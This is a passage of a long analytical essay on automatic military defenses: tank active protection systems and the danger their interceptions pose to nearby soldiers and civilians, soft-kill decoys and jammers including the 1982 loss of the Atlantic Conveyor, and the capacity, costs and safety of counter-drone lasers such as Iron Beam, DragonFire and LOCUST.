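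Drozd's fragments spread widely and could hit people far from the rocket's path. Arena's downward burst sends many of its fragments into the ground close to the tank, but the distance in Geibel's article suggests that plenty still travel outward.

Trophy's burst is much narrower than Drozd's. The Rafael official rejected a comparison with a shotgun and called the burst "a sniper shot". If the slugs spread over 20 degrees, and the real spread is probably narrower, only one in 18 people scattered evenly around the tank would be in that sector. Soldiers sheltering on the side away from the enemy would be outside it. A family in a doorway between the tank and the shooter could be inside it, and they would face a denser burst than Drozd's because the metal is concentrated in a smaller area.

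Trophy fires slugs at an incoming warhead, and the explosive charge that forms them causes a blast beside the turret. Slugs that miss the warhead keep going until they hit something else. Leonardo DRS (2023), Rafael's American partner, describes the interception as "kinetic (non-explosive)", which is true only of the slugs.

Iron Fist relies on blast, which suits a crowded street better than fragments because it doesn't carry as far. But its interceptor flies out from the vehicle before exploding, so it may go off next to someone who thought they were at a safe distance. DOT&E describes the system as destroying or diverting the incoming rocket. A diverted rocket may still have a working warhead, and in a town it may hit a house.

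Iron Curtain kept the interception within inches of the vehicle, which is safer for people across the street but more dangerous for anyone leaning on the hull. In the 2018 trials, DOT&E found that even successful interceptions regularly damaged the Stryker's armor, so the Army would have had to add more armor to use the system. A heavy tank can absorb the remains of a rocket destroyed at close range, but a light vehicle needs the interception to happen farther out, where other people may be standing.

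### Keeping soldiers away from the tank

The simplest safeguard is for soldiers to keep their distance from the vehicle at all times, because they may not have time to move away once a weapon is fired. At 3 meters per second, a reasonable pace for someone with a rifle and body armor, a soldier needs 10 seconds to cover 30 meters. The soldier might have that long if a missile is fired from 3 kilometers away, but not if a grenade is fired from across a street.

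Keeping soldiers away from a protected vehicle causes the most problems in cities. A tank crew sees poorly close to the hull and has trouble watching upper floors, so it depends on soldiers on foot to check the windows and cellars where someone could fire a grenade. Moving those soldiers 30 meters away makes it easier for an attacker to get close. The APS would then have to stop rockets that the infantry might have kept from being fired.

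Soldiers may not keep the distance anyway. According to the Rafael official, infantry are already supposed to stay well clear of armored vehicles under standard Israeli procedure, to avoid being run over, but in combat they often take cover behind a tank. The official said Trophy had not changed this. If so, the people most likely to be near an interception are soldiers under fire with good reason to stay there.

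### Switching it off

A commander can switch the APS off when soldiers or civilians come close. The Congressional Research Service points out that this could limit the system's use in cities, and that an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it, for example by waiting to attack until troops dismount.

A rough calculation suggests when switching off is worthwhile. In the 2006 Lebanon war, according to figures the Congressional Research Service cites, missiles hit about 50 Israeli Merkava tanks and caused 23 crew casualties, or 0.46 per tank hit. An APS that stops 85 percent of such missiles prevents

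0.85 × 0.46 ≈ 0.39 crew casualties per attack

If each person nearby has a 1 percent risk of injury, the APS harms fewer people than it saves as long as fewer than 39 people are nearby. If the risk is 5 percent, the limit falls to about 8, roughly an infantry squad. This calculation leaves out the people nearby whom the rocket would have hurt, and counting them would strengthen the case for leaving the system on. It also gives a bystander's injury the same weight as a crew member's, which an army may have no right to do.

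Switching off the system on one side of the vehicle is less drastic than switching it off entirely. Rafael advertises a "pre-defined safety zone" for friendly troops, and Leonardo DRS offers protection zones that users can set. Neither company explains how precisely or how quickly a crew can set these zones.

American sergeants asked for something similar on the Bradley, which carries infantry. They worked with Iron Fist at Aberdeen, Maryland, in September 2022, and advised that the commander should be able to put chosen zones in standby while soldiers get in and out, according to DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*. The request suggests that the version they saw lacked this control or made it hard to use. Putting a zone in standby would also leave a gap in the defense while a squad stood bunched together at the door. The issue is becoming a practical one, as Shephard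 Media's *Active vehicle protection comes to the forefront* reports a $228 million order for Iron Fist systems for Bradleys.

An interlock could automatically stop the system from firing over an open hatch. Trophy evidently had none that blocked every such shot, because the Rafael official described interceptions while a tank commander's head was out of the hatch, and one while a commander was climbing out. The official said none of them was hurt. Commanders put their heads out to see better, so a strict interlock would remove the protection when they were most exposed.

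Another option is to use a harmless countermeasure first. NATIBO's paper describes a concept in which the commander chooses the response to missiles fired from medium or long range, and the system acts by itself mainly at short range. The commander could then choose smoke when infantry are alongside. In Defense Daily's *Army Considering Vehicle Active Protection Systems in Light of Recent Safety Advances*, an Army general named Williamson says that electronic means could defeat up to 90 percent of anti-tank guided missiles without endangering troops on foot. Electronic means can't defeat unguided grenades, which have no guidance to disrupt.

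### Training for an explosion nobody announces

Warning signs on the turret can remind soldiers of a safe distance they have already learned. The signs don't help a civilian who can't read them or is behind a wall, so safety depends mostly on training.

Congress ordered tests of several systems in its defense law for fiscal year 2008. After the tests, the US Army found that it had no tactics or procedures for using an APS. In late 2018, a platoon with Trophy on its tanks fought a mock battle at Fort Bliss, Texas. DOT&E reported that the exercise had no equipment to assess casualties from the APS as they occurred, which hindered the unit's efforts to develop tactics. Without that equipment, no one could tell soldiers who walked too close to a tank that the APS would have hit them. The Army had no plans to develop such equipment, though it was working on simulators and other training aids.

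Soldiers also need to watch tanks other than their own. The Congressional Budget Office asked in 2012 what would happen if several vehicles identified the same rocket as a threat, and found no settled answer. If two tanks fire at the rocket, infantry well clear of one tank may be close to where the other intercepts it.

### Injuries and false firings

ASDNews' *Final Trophy Active Protection Systems Delivered to US Army* (2021) reports the makers' claim that Trophy had made numerous interceptions since 2011 with no injuries to crews or soldiers on foot. The claim doesn't mention civilians. It also predates the war that began in October 2023, in which most of Trophy's reported interceptions took place.

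The makers' other figures should be treated with caution. According to the 2021 announcement, Trophy had more than a million operating hours, but Rafael was still citing 500,000 hours of operational use in 2024. The companies may have counted different things, such as time switched on and time in combat zones. Neither figure shows how many interceptions took place with someone nearby, so both are of little use for judging the danger to people.

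In 2017 the US Army ran 46 live-fire tests of Trophy, and seven of them measured fragments that could injure soldiers on foot, but DOT&E's public report doesn't give the results. The seven belonged to a group of tests in which the program manager changed or dropped any engagement that Rafael did not expect to succeed, so they probably left out the interceptions most likely to go wrong. The Army also postponed its tests in urban surroundings, where bystanders are most likely to be near the vehicle.

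Later results are in a classified report from June 2020, according to DOT&E. The public summaries for the next two years treat debris mainly as a danger to the tank. They find that the Abrams's armor adequately protects it, but people outside have no such armor. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank with Trophy* says that the Army had documented no operational requirements for Trophy. Safety boards may have set their own limits, but the testers had no official limit on the danger to nearby soldiers.

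The lack of reported injuries is also weak evidence because it is hard to tell which injuries the system caused. When an interceptor and a warhead go off close together, a medic sees fragment wounds and has little reason to ask which explosion caused them. If anyone investigates the incident, it is the army that runs the system. To link a civilian's injury during fighting in Gaza or Lebanon to Trophy, an investigator would have to recover the fragments and match them to the system. A public count of injuries would require this kind of work, and neither the makers' claims nor the American test summaries contain such a count.

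False firings should be easier to notice, since the crew can see that an interceptor has been used. Israel claimed there were none in the 2014 Gaza war. Leonardo DRS calls Trophy's false alarm rate "extremely low", but even one false firing in 100,000 hours would mean ten unexplained explosions in a million hours. The Congressional Budget Office warned that objects on a battlefield can create false targets, and the Army's 2017 trials included two tests with scrap metal on the ground to see whether it confused the radar. The public report doesn't give the results.

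Bullets or splinters could also detonate a charge without a command from the computer, so Arena's designers armored the silos that hold the charges. The armor protects nearby soldiers as well as the crew, whether or not the system is on.

### Who weighs the harm to civilians

The law of war forbids attacks expected to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check this. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but both accept the basic rule. An APS makes the rule hard to apply because nobody decides on a particular interception.

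A commander who uses an APS in a crowded street can't ignore civilians, whether or not an interception counts as an attack under the protocol. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence", and destroying the adversary's rocket in flight arguably fits. A government lawyer might argue that an interception is not an attack because it is aimed at a rocket and not at a person, but even then the protocol requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations.

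The natural time to weigh the danger to people nearby is when the commander decides whether to switch the system on. The commander knows roughly where the tank is going, how likely an ambush is and whether people still live there. One decision can reasonably cover a whole drive on an empty road, but in a city the facts change too quickly. A tank moving at 5 meters per second passes 300 meters of doorways in a minute, and the commander can't reconsider at each one. The commander therefore has to judge the district as a whole and revise that judgment when something important changes, such as a crowd coming out into the street.

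The commander also needs to know how dangerous the system is to people nearby. If the risk to a bystander really is below 1 percent, protecting four crew members from a likely missile would justify switching the system on in most streets. But that choice is much harder to defend where civilians can't move away if the danger resembles Arena's, which requires infantry to stay 20 to 30 meters away. A tank commander can't measure the risk, so the army that approved the system has to measure it and give crews usable guidance, such as a safety distance and a rule for streets with people in them. The army can do this without publishing the test results.

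## Decoys, smoke and jamming: automatic defenses that do not shoot

Soft-kill defenses are much less dangerous than interceptors to people beside a tank, because they don't set off an explosion there. Armed forces let machines trigger many of them without a person's approval, and hardly anyone objects. But a missile that misses its target keeps flying and can hit something else. In 1982 two missiles flew through the decoys around one British ship and hit another, killing twelve men.

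### Chaff

A radar-guided anti-ship missile steers toward a strong radar echo, and chaff offers it other echoes to choose from. A metallized strip reflects best when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength. For a radar working at 10 gigahertz, that is

300,000,000 m/s ÷ (2 × 10,000,000,000 Hz) = 0.015 m

so a small cartridge can hold an enormous number of strips.

Ships use chaff in two ways. Distraction chaff bursts well away from the ship before the missile has locked on to a target. Seduction chaff bursts close to the ship after the missile has locked on, so that the cloud's radar echo merges with the ship's and the missile follows the cloud as the wind carries it away.

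A decoy launch starts with a warning that the ship's sensors have detected an attacking aircraft's radar or the missile itself. On British ships in 1982, an officer then decided when and where to fire. After that, only the wind moved the decoy cloud, though the crew could still turn the ship to reduce its radar echo. Decoys give no protection if nobody fires them, as happened on the *Stark*, whose crew armed the launchers but never used them.

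### Nulka

Nulka is a rocket that hovers beside a ship and imitates the ship's radar echo. Australia designed the rocket, and the United States designed the electronics. Defense.info's *Updating the Nulka Anti-Ship Defense System* reports that more than 150 Australian, American and Canadian vessels carry it.

Lockheed Martin's 2011 brochure *Nulka* describes how the decoy works. The ship's electronic warfare or weapons control system warns of a missile and gives its direction. A processor picks the best launcher, calculates a flight path and loads it into the decoy. Once launched, the decoy flies itself, picks up the missile's radar signal and sends back a stronger copy. At first this false echo overlaps the ship's real one, so the missile's radar detects no sudden jump. The decoy then moves slowly away. If it drifts at an assumed 10 meters per second, a missile deceived 10 kilometers out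 will arrive 33 seconds later and pass more than 300 meters from the ship.

The crew can launch Nulka themselves or let the ship's systems launch it automatically, but they can't steer it after launch. The brochure lists the incoming missile's direction and the ship's own position data as inputs to the flight path, but doesn't mention the positions of neighboring ships. A ship's combat system might supply those positions, since the U.S. Navy says Nulka can work with that system or alone.

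Defense.info notes that there is very little public evidence of how well the decoy works against real missiles. A ship under attack will usually fire interceptors as well, which makes it hard to tell whether the decoy or the interceptors saved it.

### Lamps and smoke on tanks

Many anti-tank missiles carry a flare in the tail. While the gunner keeps the sight on the tank, the launcher tracks the flare, measures how far it is from the line of sight and sends corrections to the missile. The infrared lamps of the Russian Shtora-1 imitate that flare. If the launcher, which may be kilometers away, tracks a lamp instead, it sends the wrong corrections, and the missile, still working normally, flies wide or into the ground.

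Smoke counters weapons that follow a laser beam and hides the tank from gunners. The German system MUSS, made by Hensoldt, combines smoke with jamming. According to Mönch's *Capabilities to be Doubled*, it has four warning sensors, a central unit, an infrared jammer and a smoke launcher that can fire in a chosen direction. When the sensors detect an approaching missile or a laser pointed at the vehicle, the system jams the launcher or puts smoke in the way. Macey (2024), in *Next-Gen Fully Autonomous Self-Protection System with Improved Sensor Technology*, reports that the second version jams with a laser.

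A missile flying at 200 meters per second takes 15 seconds to arrive from 3 kilometers away, which leaves time for smoke to spread, but only 2 seconds from 400 meters. The crew's main choices are whether to switch the system on and where to drive once the smoke hides them.

Hensoldt's *MUSS 2.0* describes MUSS as the only soft-kill system for ground vehicles that is in operational use and has been delivered in series, with more than 350 sets for Germany's Puma fighting vehicle. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that Russia has fitted Shtora to its tanks for decades. Syria has also used its own infrared jammers since 2016. Accounts of the Syrian system say it defeated 80 percent of missiles, but that figure is as hard to check as the one for Drozd.

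### Lasers on aircraft

Large aircraft are easy targets for shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles. The US Air Force's Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures system detects a missile's hot exhaust and calculates whether the missile is heading for the aircraft. A small turret then aims a laser at the missile's seeker. The laser flickers in a pattern that the seeker misreads as a target off to one side, so the missile steers away.

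The system needs no action from the crew during the sequence, and a display tells them when it has jammed a missile. A missile averaging 500 meters per second covers 3 kilometers in 6 seconds, so a pilot who had to approve the laser would use up much of the time the laser needs to work. The crew can leave the system off or maneuver while it operates.

### Why few people object

All four defenses act on a sensor, or on what a sensor can detect, and none is meant to injure anyone. A false alarm usually wastes a cartridge or a few seconds of light, whereas a Phalanx that mistakes a jet for a missile can kill the crew. Most of the effects also end by themselves. Smoke clears, chaff falls, and a jammed launcher works again once the lamp goes off.

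The US government has put part of this reasoning into policy. In 2012 a Department of Defense directive allowed autonomous weapons to use non-lethal force against equipment without physically striking it, such as some kinds of electronic attack. Its replacement, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), still covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force in general. But according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), such force against equipment doesn't need the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 directive as the latest version.

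So the Pentagon relies on the first reason, that these systems don't kill and are aimed at objects. The exemption doesn't mention that false alarms do little harm. It refers to a separate policy on non-lethal weapons, which includes the phrase "relatively reversible effects", but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*, that policy doesn't apply to electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The 2023 directive, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published with notes, excludes unarmed platforms. The Nulka decoy carries no warhead, so a lawyer could argue that it falls outside the directive altogether.

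Campaigners seem to say little about automatic defenses that do not shoot. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive and recommended open reviews with few waivers, national law, and a new treaty on autonomous weapons. None of these recommendations singles out decoys or jammers for restriction or exemption. This omission is only weak evidence that campaigners consider such systems acceptable, since they have more alarming weapons to worry about.

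### The loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired Exocet missiles at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers HMS *Hermes* and HMS *Invincible* and the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was carrying helicopters and stores. Brooks (2022), who had served aboard the *Atlantic Conveyor* as an officer, reconstructed the attack from ships' logs, official papers and interviews in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*

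The *Conveyor* had no chaff launchers. Brooks says there was no time to install any when the navy converted her, but the Times' *Legal fears left Atlantic Conveyor defenceless* (2007) reported that government lawyers had feared it was illegal to put weapon systems on a commercial ship. Both reasons may have played a part, but the legal one explains the lack of guns better than the lack of chaff, which is hardly a weapon.

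An Exocet flies most of the way toward coordinates from the launch aircraft and switches on its own radar only near the end. Chaff can't divert the missile until its radar is on, as *The Exocet Threat* explains. Ships under attack therefore try to have chaff in the air by the time the radar switches on.

Radar operators on the frigate HMS *Ambuscade* saw the missiles leave the aircraft 22 miles away. At about 10 miles a minute, they would reach the ship in a little over two minutes. An officer fired three chaff shells from the frigate's gun, then chaff rockets, and *Hermes* also fired chaff. The missiles passed through the cloud behind *Ambuscade*, apparently lost whatever they had locked on to, and searched again. *Hermes* and the *Conveyor* lay ahead, and both missiles hit the *Conveyor*.

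A week later the Ministry of Defence told the prime minister that *Ambuscade*'s chaff had lured the missiles away from the ship and that they had then homed in on the *Conveyor*. In April 1983 a minister told Parliament that the missiles had "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the merchant ship at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). A sailor on *Ambuscade* had written much the same to his parents two days after the attack, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Brooks agrees about the chaff but thinks the pilots had aimed at *Hermes*, which lay beyond *Ambuscade* on almost the same line.

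A survivor's account, *The Conveyor's Last Voyage*, says the official Board of Inquiry was meant to find out what more the crew could have done to save the ship after the missiles hit. Think Defence, a British defense blog, quotes the Board's finding that two Exocets struck the left side near the stern, 10 to 12 feet above the waterline, while the ship was turning left. According to Brooks, the Board also established that *Hermes* had ordered the turn. Neither Think Defence nor Brooks quotes a finding by the Board that chaff sent the missiles to the *Conveyor*. That explanation comes from the ministry, the minister and the witnesses. It is probably right, but some of the Board's witness statements remain closed, according to The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict*.

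The turn may have mattered as much as the chaff. The plan was for the *Conveyor* to point her stern at any missile, which meant steering 130 degrees. *Hermes* told her to steer 040, which would put her side-on. A ship of length *L* and width *B*, lying at an angle *θ* to the missile's path, looks about *L* sin *θ* + *B* cos *θ* wide. For a ship 210 meters long and 28 meters wide, that gives:

| Heading | Angle to the missiles' path | Apparent width |
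|---|---|---|
| 130°, as planned | 0° | 28 m |
| 170°, before the turn | 40° | 156 m |
| 090°, partway through the turn | 40° | 156 m |
| 040°, as ordered | 90° | 210 m |

Brooks thinks the ship was close to 040 when the missiles hit. The Board recorded that she was passing through about 90 degrees, probably her compass heading. It also recorded that the missiles approached from 30 degrees off her stern, which fits the Board's heading better than Brooks's. If the Board is right, the order left her looking about as wide as before the turn, but more than five times as wide as she would have looked stern-on. This is only a rough guide, because radar echoes depend on shape as well as width.

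After the attack the British commander, Admiral Sandy Woodward, wrote in his diary that using merchant ships as "spare targets" was probably not a good idea unless they had chaff. He later told Brooks that he would never have authorized turning the *Conveyor* into danger. Brooks suspects a slip of the tongue. The ship was steering 170, and a turn left *by* 40 degrees would have put her on exactly the right course, but someone may have sent the order as a turn left *to* 040.

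The chaff probably caused a second accident within moments. Six of *Invincible*'s anti-aircraft missiles exploded near *Hermes*, and Brooks thinks *Invincible* had fired them at *Hermes*'s chaff. The *Jarrett*'s gun fired at chaff in a similar accident nine years later.

The loss of the *Conveyor* shows that decoys can hurt people, though it isn't evidence against automatic launchers in particular, because people fired the chaff and ordered the turn. An automatic launcher might have fired sooner, but it would have spared the *Conveyor* only if its program took account of a large ship nearby with no decoys.

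### Fire and light

Some soft-kill devices can also do harm directly. Decoy flares burn hot enough to start fires, and in May 2007 a flare from an American F-16 over a training range in New Jersey set off a forest fire that burned more than 10,000 acres. Smoke grenades can injure someone standing in front of the launcher, and a vehicle that fires them automatically gives that person no warning.

Lasers can damage eyes, but the risk depends on wavelength, because the front of the eye absorbs longer infrared wavelengths before they reach the retina. A 1995 protocol to the UN arms convention bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't cover accidental blinding by a lawful laser aimed at optical equipment, so it doesn't ban laser jammers.

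### Sending a missile somewhere else

One view is that a decoy isn't a use of force. The attacker launched the missile and is responsible for where it lands. The ship's crew adds no explosive, picks no victim, and usually can't predict where the missile will go. Waiting for an officer to decide would use up the seconds in which the decoy could work, and the missile would probably hit a ship with hundreds of people aboard.

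The opposite view is that the crew is redirecting a missile already in flight, which requires judgment when it is likely to hit someone else. *Ambuscade*'s officers knew that the *Conveyor* was two or three miles away. If a hospital ship had been there instead, few people would call the direction of the chaff a purely technical matter. The laws of war impose a duty of constant care for civilians in military operations generally, and that duty is not obviously limited to weapons that explode.

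The second view is more convincing about planning than about the moment of launch. An officer with two minutes can't trace every path a missile might take after it leaves the chaff. But a commander knows hours earlier which ships have no decoys, and can station them outside the area that a diverted missile is likely to search. A navy can also program a launcher to avoid drawing missiles toward a particular ship. People make these judgments about force before the attack, so they take no time during it.

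### Jammers and interceptors under one computer

Manufacturers now offer to combine soft-kill and hard-kill defenses. Mönch reports that Hensoldt sells the new MUSS alone or as part of a "layered system". At sea, Trevithick's September 2026 article on American destroyers lists jammers, interceptors and lasers as options for defending against drones. Neither source gives a success rate for the two kinds of defense working together.

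The computer's main problem is determining whether the jamming has worked. A tank's system fires only at missiles it predicts will hit the tank, so it does not launch an interceptor if a jammed missile veers away. The task is harder for a ship's gun, because Phalanx also accepts as targets objects that could still turn toward the ship. It may therefore keep firing at a missile that is already chasing a decoy, using up ammunition that the ship needs for the next missile.

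A computer could also make the choice that NATIBO's concept left to the commander, using smoke first when soldiers are alongside the tank. It would have to detect the soldiers, or the commander would have to tell it about them before the missile is launched.

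## Laser defenses at sea and on land

A laser much more powerful than those that dazzle missile seekers can heat a missile or drone until part of it fails. Like Phalanx, it is a hard-kill weapon, but it fires no shells that come down elsewhere. It can keep firing as long as it has electricity and cooling. Navies and armies want such lasers mainly for large drone attacks, when guns run out of ammunition and an interceptor may cost far more than the drone it destroys.

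### How a beam brings down a drone

A laser doesn't have to aim ahead of its target, as a gun does, because light covers 2 kilometers in 7 millionths of a second, and a drone flying at 50 meters per second moves a third of a millimeter in that time. But a laser does damage slowly, so the beam has to stay on the same patch of a moving aircraft while the heat builds up.

A small patch heats faster than a large one. Light of wavelength *λ*, leaving a mirror of diameter *D*, can't focus at distance *R* to a spot narrower than about 2.44*λR/D*. AeroVironment's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026), an article by the maker of an American counter-drone laser called LOCUST, describes its beam as near-infrared, from the same class of laser that factories use to weld metal. With a typical wavelength of 1.07 micrometers and a mirror 30 centimeters across, the smallest spot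 at 2 kilometers is

2.44 × 0.00000107 m × 2,000 m ÷ 0.3 m ≈ 0.017 m

Real spots are larger because the mount shakes and pockets of warm and cool air bend parts of the beam in different directions. The beam also warms the air it passes through, which spreads the beam further, so adding power doesn't always help. According to Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026), the Israeli laser Iron Beam uses adaptive optics, which correct for the disturbed air by reshaping the beam before it leaves. A spot 5 centimeters wide at 2 kilometers is a reasonable guess for a good system.

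Haze and rain scatter and absorb some of the laser's light before it reaches the target. If clear air lets through 90 percent of the light per kilometer, 81 percent is left after two kilometers. Over the same distance, haze that lets through 65 percent per kilometer leaves 42 percent, and fog that lets through 10 percent leaves 1 percent, too little for the laser to be useful.

Suppose the target has an aluminum skin 2 millimeters thick. Melting a disc 5 centimeters across takes about 10.6 kilojoules. If a 50-kilowatt laser fires through clear air and the metal absorbs a fifth of the light and reflects the rest, the time needed is

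10.6 kJ ÷ (50 kW × 0.81 × 0.2) ≈ 1.3 s

Heat leaking into the surrounding metal would lengthen the time a laser needs to melt through its target. But many drones are plastic, and a beam aimed at a motor or battery may not have to melt a hole.

### How many targets in a minute

Between targets the turret has to turn, settle and find a point to aim at. If that takes 2 seconds, the laser can handle

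60 s ÷ (1.3 s + 2 s) ≈ 18 targets a minute

The number falls quickly in worse conditions, because a spot twice as wide has four times the area and takes four times as long to heat. The last column shows how many drones the laser could stop if they all arrived together at 50 meters per second and the crew wanted to bring them down between 2 kilometers and 500 meters from the ship.

| Conditions | Time on each target | Targets in a minute | Drones stopped in 30 s |
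|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, 5 cm spot | 1.3 s | 18 | 9 |
| Haze, 5 cm spot | 2.5 s | 13 | 6 |
| Clear air, 10 cm spot | 5.2 s | 8 | 4 |
| Haze, 10 cm spot | 10.1 s | 5 | 2 |

These figures are a little pessimistic for the later drones, because the laser's spot shrinks as they come closer. One laser might stop all eight drones in the earlier Phalanx example on a clear day, but only a few in haze. A subsonic missile crosses the same stretch in 5 seconds, which leaves time to stop one or two at best. Missiles also usually have tougher bodies than drones.

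### HELIOS, DragonFire and Iron Beam

Official announcements about these lasers have run well ahead of their use.

| Laser | Design power | What it has fired at | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELIOS (US Navy) | About 60 kW | A target imitating a cruise missile | Shipboard trials |
| DragonFire (UK) | About 50 kW | Drones, in trials | Due on a destroyer in 2027 |
| Iron Beam (Israel) | About 100 kW | About 40 drones in 2024, using various versions | One delivered by August; more on the way |
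| LOCUST (US Army) | 20 kW in one version | Drones on the Mexican border, and a balloon | In use |

Соколов (2025) reported in the Russian magazine Profile that the US Navy tested HELIOS in late 2024 against a target that imitated a cruise missile. A cruise missile is a much harder target than a quadcopter, but one trial doesn't establish how often the laser would succeed. *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy's top officer ordered the service in September 2026 to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible. The order suggests that few ships had useful ones by then.

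The British government has bought the DragonFire laser for its Type 45 destroyers under a contract worth the equivalent of $414 million, according to *UK Royal Navy to equip MBDA's drone-frying lasers by 2027* (Ruitenberg, 2025). The following summer, an official declined to confirm the 2027 date (Thomas, 2026, *UK official fails to confirm 2027 timeline for Type 45 lasers*). By November, the government still planned to install the first laser in 2027 and was also considering a version for use on land, according to *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials* (Servaes, 2026). The original schedule had the laser entering service in 2032, so it would still be early even if it were delayed by a year or two.

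Israel has announced the success of its Iron Beam laser several times. The Defense Ministry called it operational in September 2025 and handed the first one to the military that December. But in August 2026 a senior defense official said the military still had only one, which was not ready for use. *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reports that the chairman of Rafael, which makes the system, had expected the remaining work to take a few days.

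During the war with Iran in early 2026, the Israeli military acknowledged that it was not using the laser regularly. The air force later explained that it would need 14 batteries to make a real difference, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. Each one reaches about 10 kilometers, so 14 of them would cover at most

14 × π × (10 km)² ≈ 4,400 km²

or about a fifth of Israel. That is enough to guard some cities and bases. The laser would also be weak at the edge of its range, because a spot at 10 kilometers is five times as wide as one at 2 kilometers and takes at least 25 times as long to heat.

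The best combat evidence dates from the fall of 2024, when Israeli lasers shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones. The Jerusalem Post attributes these shootdowns to "various forms" of Iron Beam, which has a smaller relative called Lite Beam, so the full-sized system may have made few of them. The newspaper reported in November 2026 that Israel was making strong progress on building more of the lasers and expected to use them more widely by the end of the year. They would work alongside Iron Dome, the missile system that now stops most short-range rockets. Israel tested the two together that summer to prepare for large attacks (Tzally Greenberg, 2026, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses*).

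The advertised cost per shot is very low for all these programs. The UK Ministry of Defence has put DragonFire's at about £10, Zomer gives a few shekels for Iron Beam, and AeroVironment's chief executive says $3 to $5 for LOCUST. The electricity costs even less. A laser that converts a third of its electricity into light uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to fire a 100-kilowatt beam for 5 seconds, which costs roughly 10 cents from the mains.

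A laser is cheap only for a force that expects to fire it very often, because the machine itself costs far more than a shot. If the lasers in the DragonFire contract destroy 10,000 drones over their lifetime, the contract adds about $41,000 to the cost of destroying each one. At 100,000 drones, it adds about $4,100.

### When the magazine doesn't run out

Phalanx has 21 seconds of ammunition, which gives its crew a reason not to shoot at doubtful targets, apart from any concern about what they might hit. Lasers remove that reason. An American official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* praises their "deep magazines" and says they can be used against swarms.

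Because a laser shot costs only a few dollars, lasers could make careless firing more common. Commanders would have less reason to demand certainty about a target, and navies would have less reason to keep the weapon out of automatic mode. But high costs do not reliably prevent careless firing either. In February 2023, American fighter pilots fired missiles costing hundreds of thousands of dollars each at unidentified objects over North America, one of which may have been a hobby club's balloon.

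In a heavy attack, a laser is limited by time rather than ammunition. If it spends 5 seconds on a bird, every drone still to be engaged has another 5 seconds to approach. This again gives the crew a reason not to waste shots, but only while other targets are waiting. On a quiet day, when a slow object is most likely to be innocent, the crew loses almost nothing by firing at it mistakenly.

A laser also has to engage targets in the right order. Suppose a missile will arrive in 5 seconds and a drone in 10, and each takes 4 seconds to destroy. The laser can stop both if it starts with the missile, but if it starts with the drone, the missile hits. A person could work that out for two targets, but eight targets have 40,320 possible orders. Software can apply a simple rule, such as engaging the target that will arrive first, faster than any operator.

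That rule works well as long as the laser can deal with every drone. When it can't, the rule may spend the laser's time on a drone that will get through anyway, while a better program would skip that drone and protect the people the next one would hit. Somebody then has to decide whether a ship's bridge matters more than its hangar, or a power station more than a barracks. Commanders would probably have to set such priorities beforehand, because nobody can weigh them every 3 seconds.

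So lasers strengthen the case for letting a computer choose the order of targets more than the case for letting it fire without human approval. A person could approve a group of drones at once and leave the order to the computer. This works when everything in the group is clearly hostile, but the approval would also cover a friendly helicopter that the radar had wrongly included.

### What the operator does

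A person fires the LOCUST laser, while the machine tracks the target and holds the beam on it. Soldiers on the Mexican border aim it with Xbox controllers while watching camera footage on a tablet, according to The Daily Wire's *How the U.S. Is Using a Laser Weapon*. When the operator presses the button, the system first checks that the laser has locked on to a target, that its parts are working and that it isn't pointing into a blocked sector. According to AeroVironment, any one of these checks can prevent the shot.

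The LOCUST operator starts the shot and the machine can stop it, whereas a Phalanx in automatic mode fires by itself unless the operator stops it. The LOCUST arrangement is safer as long as the machine checks for the right things. A slow drone gives the operator time to start the shot.

Having a crew approve each shot may not suit every target. Zomer's account of Iron Beam covers its range, cost and delays but not who orders a shot. Israel intends to use it against mortar rounds and rockets as well as drones, and some of those are in the air for less than half a minute. A crew could still approve a shot at a single rocket in that time. Against twenty, they would face the same difficulty as the army crews in Jorgensen and Strub's trials, who fell behind as the number of aircraft grew.

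### Aircraft, eyes and satellites beyond the target

A bullet that misses falls to the ground within a few kilometers. A laser beam that misses a drone, or burns through it, carries on into the sky. According to AeroVironment, the beam is shaped like an hourglass, narrowest at the target, and its intensity falls tenfold within a few hundred meters beyond. Simple geometry supports this for a close target. A beam that narrows from 30 centimeters to 5 over one kilometer widens again at about the same rate, and half a kilometer farther on it is about 16 centimeters wide:

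(5 cm ÷ 16 cm)² ≈ 0.1

For a target 2 kilometers away, the same drop takes about a kilometer.

In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the danger to airliners by firing the Army's laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground at White Sands, New Mexico. They found no structural damage after exposures of up to 8 seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test* (2026). They fired from the laser's maximum effective range, where the beam is weakest, so the result provides less evidence that an airliner flying closer would be safe.

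Eyes are far more delicate than aluminum. Near-infrared light at this wavelength reaches the retina, and because it is invisible, nobody blinks. The usual safety limit for exposures of ten seconds or more is about 50 watts per square meter. A 20-kilowatt beam has to spread over 400 square meters to fall that low, which means a circle about 23 meters wide. At 30 centimeters of widening per kilometer, and ignoring losses in the air, that happens about 75 kilometers beyond the target:

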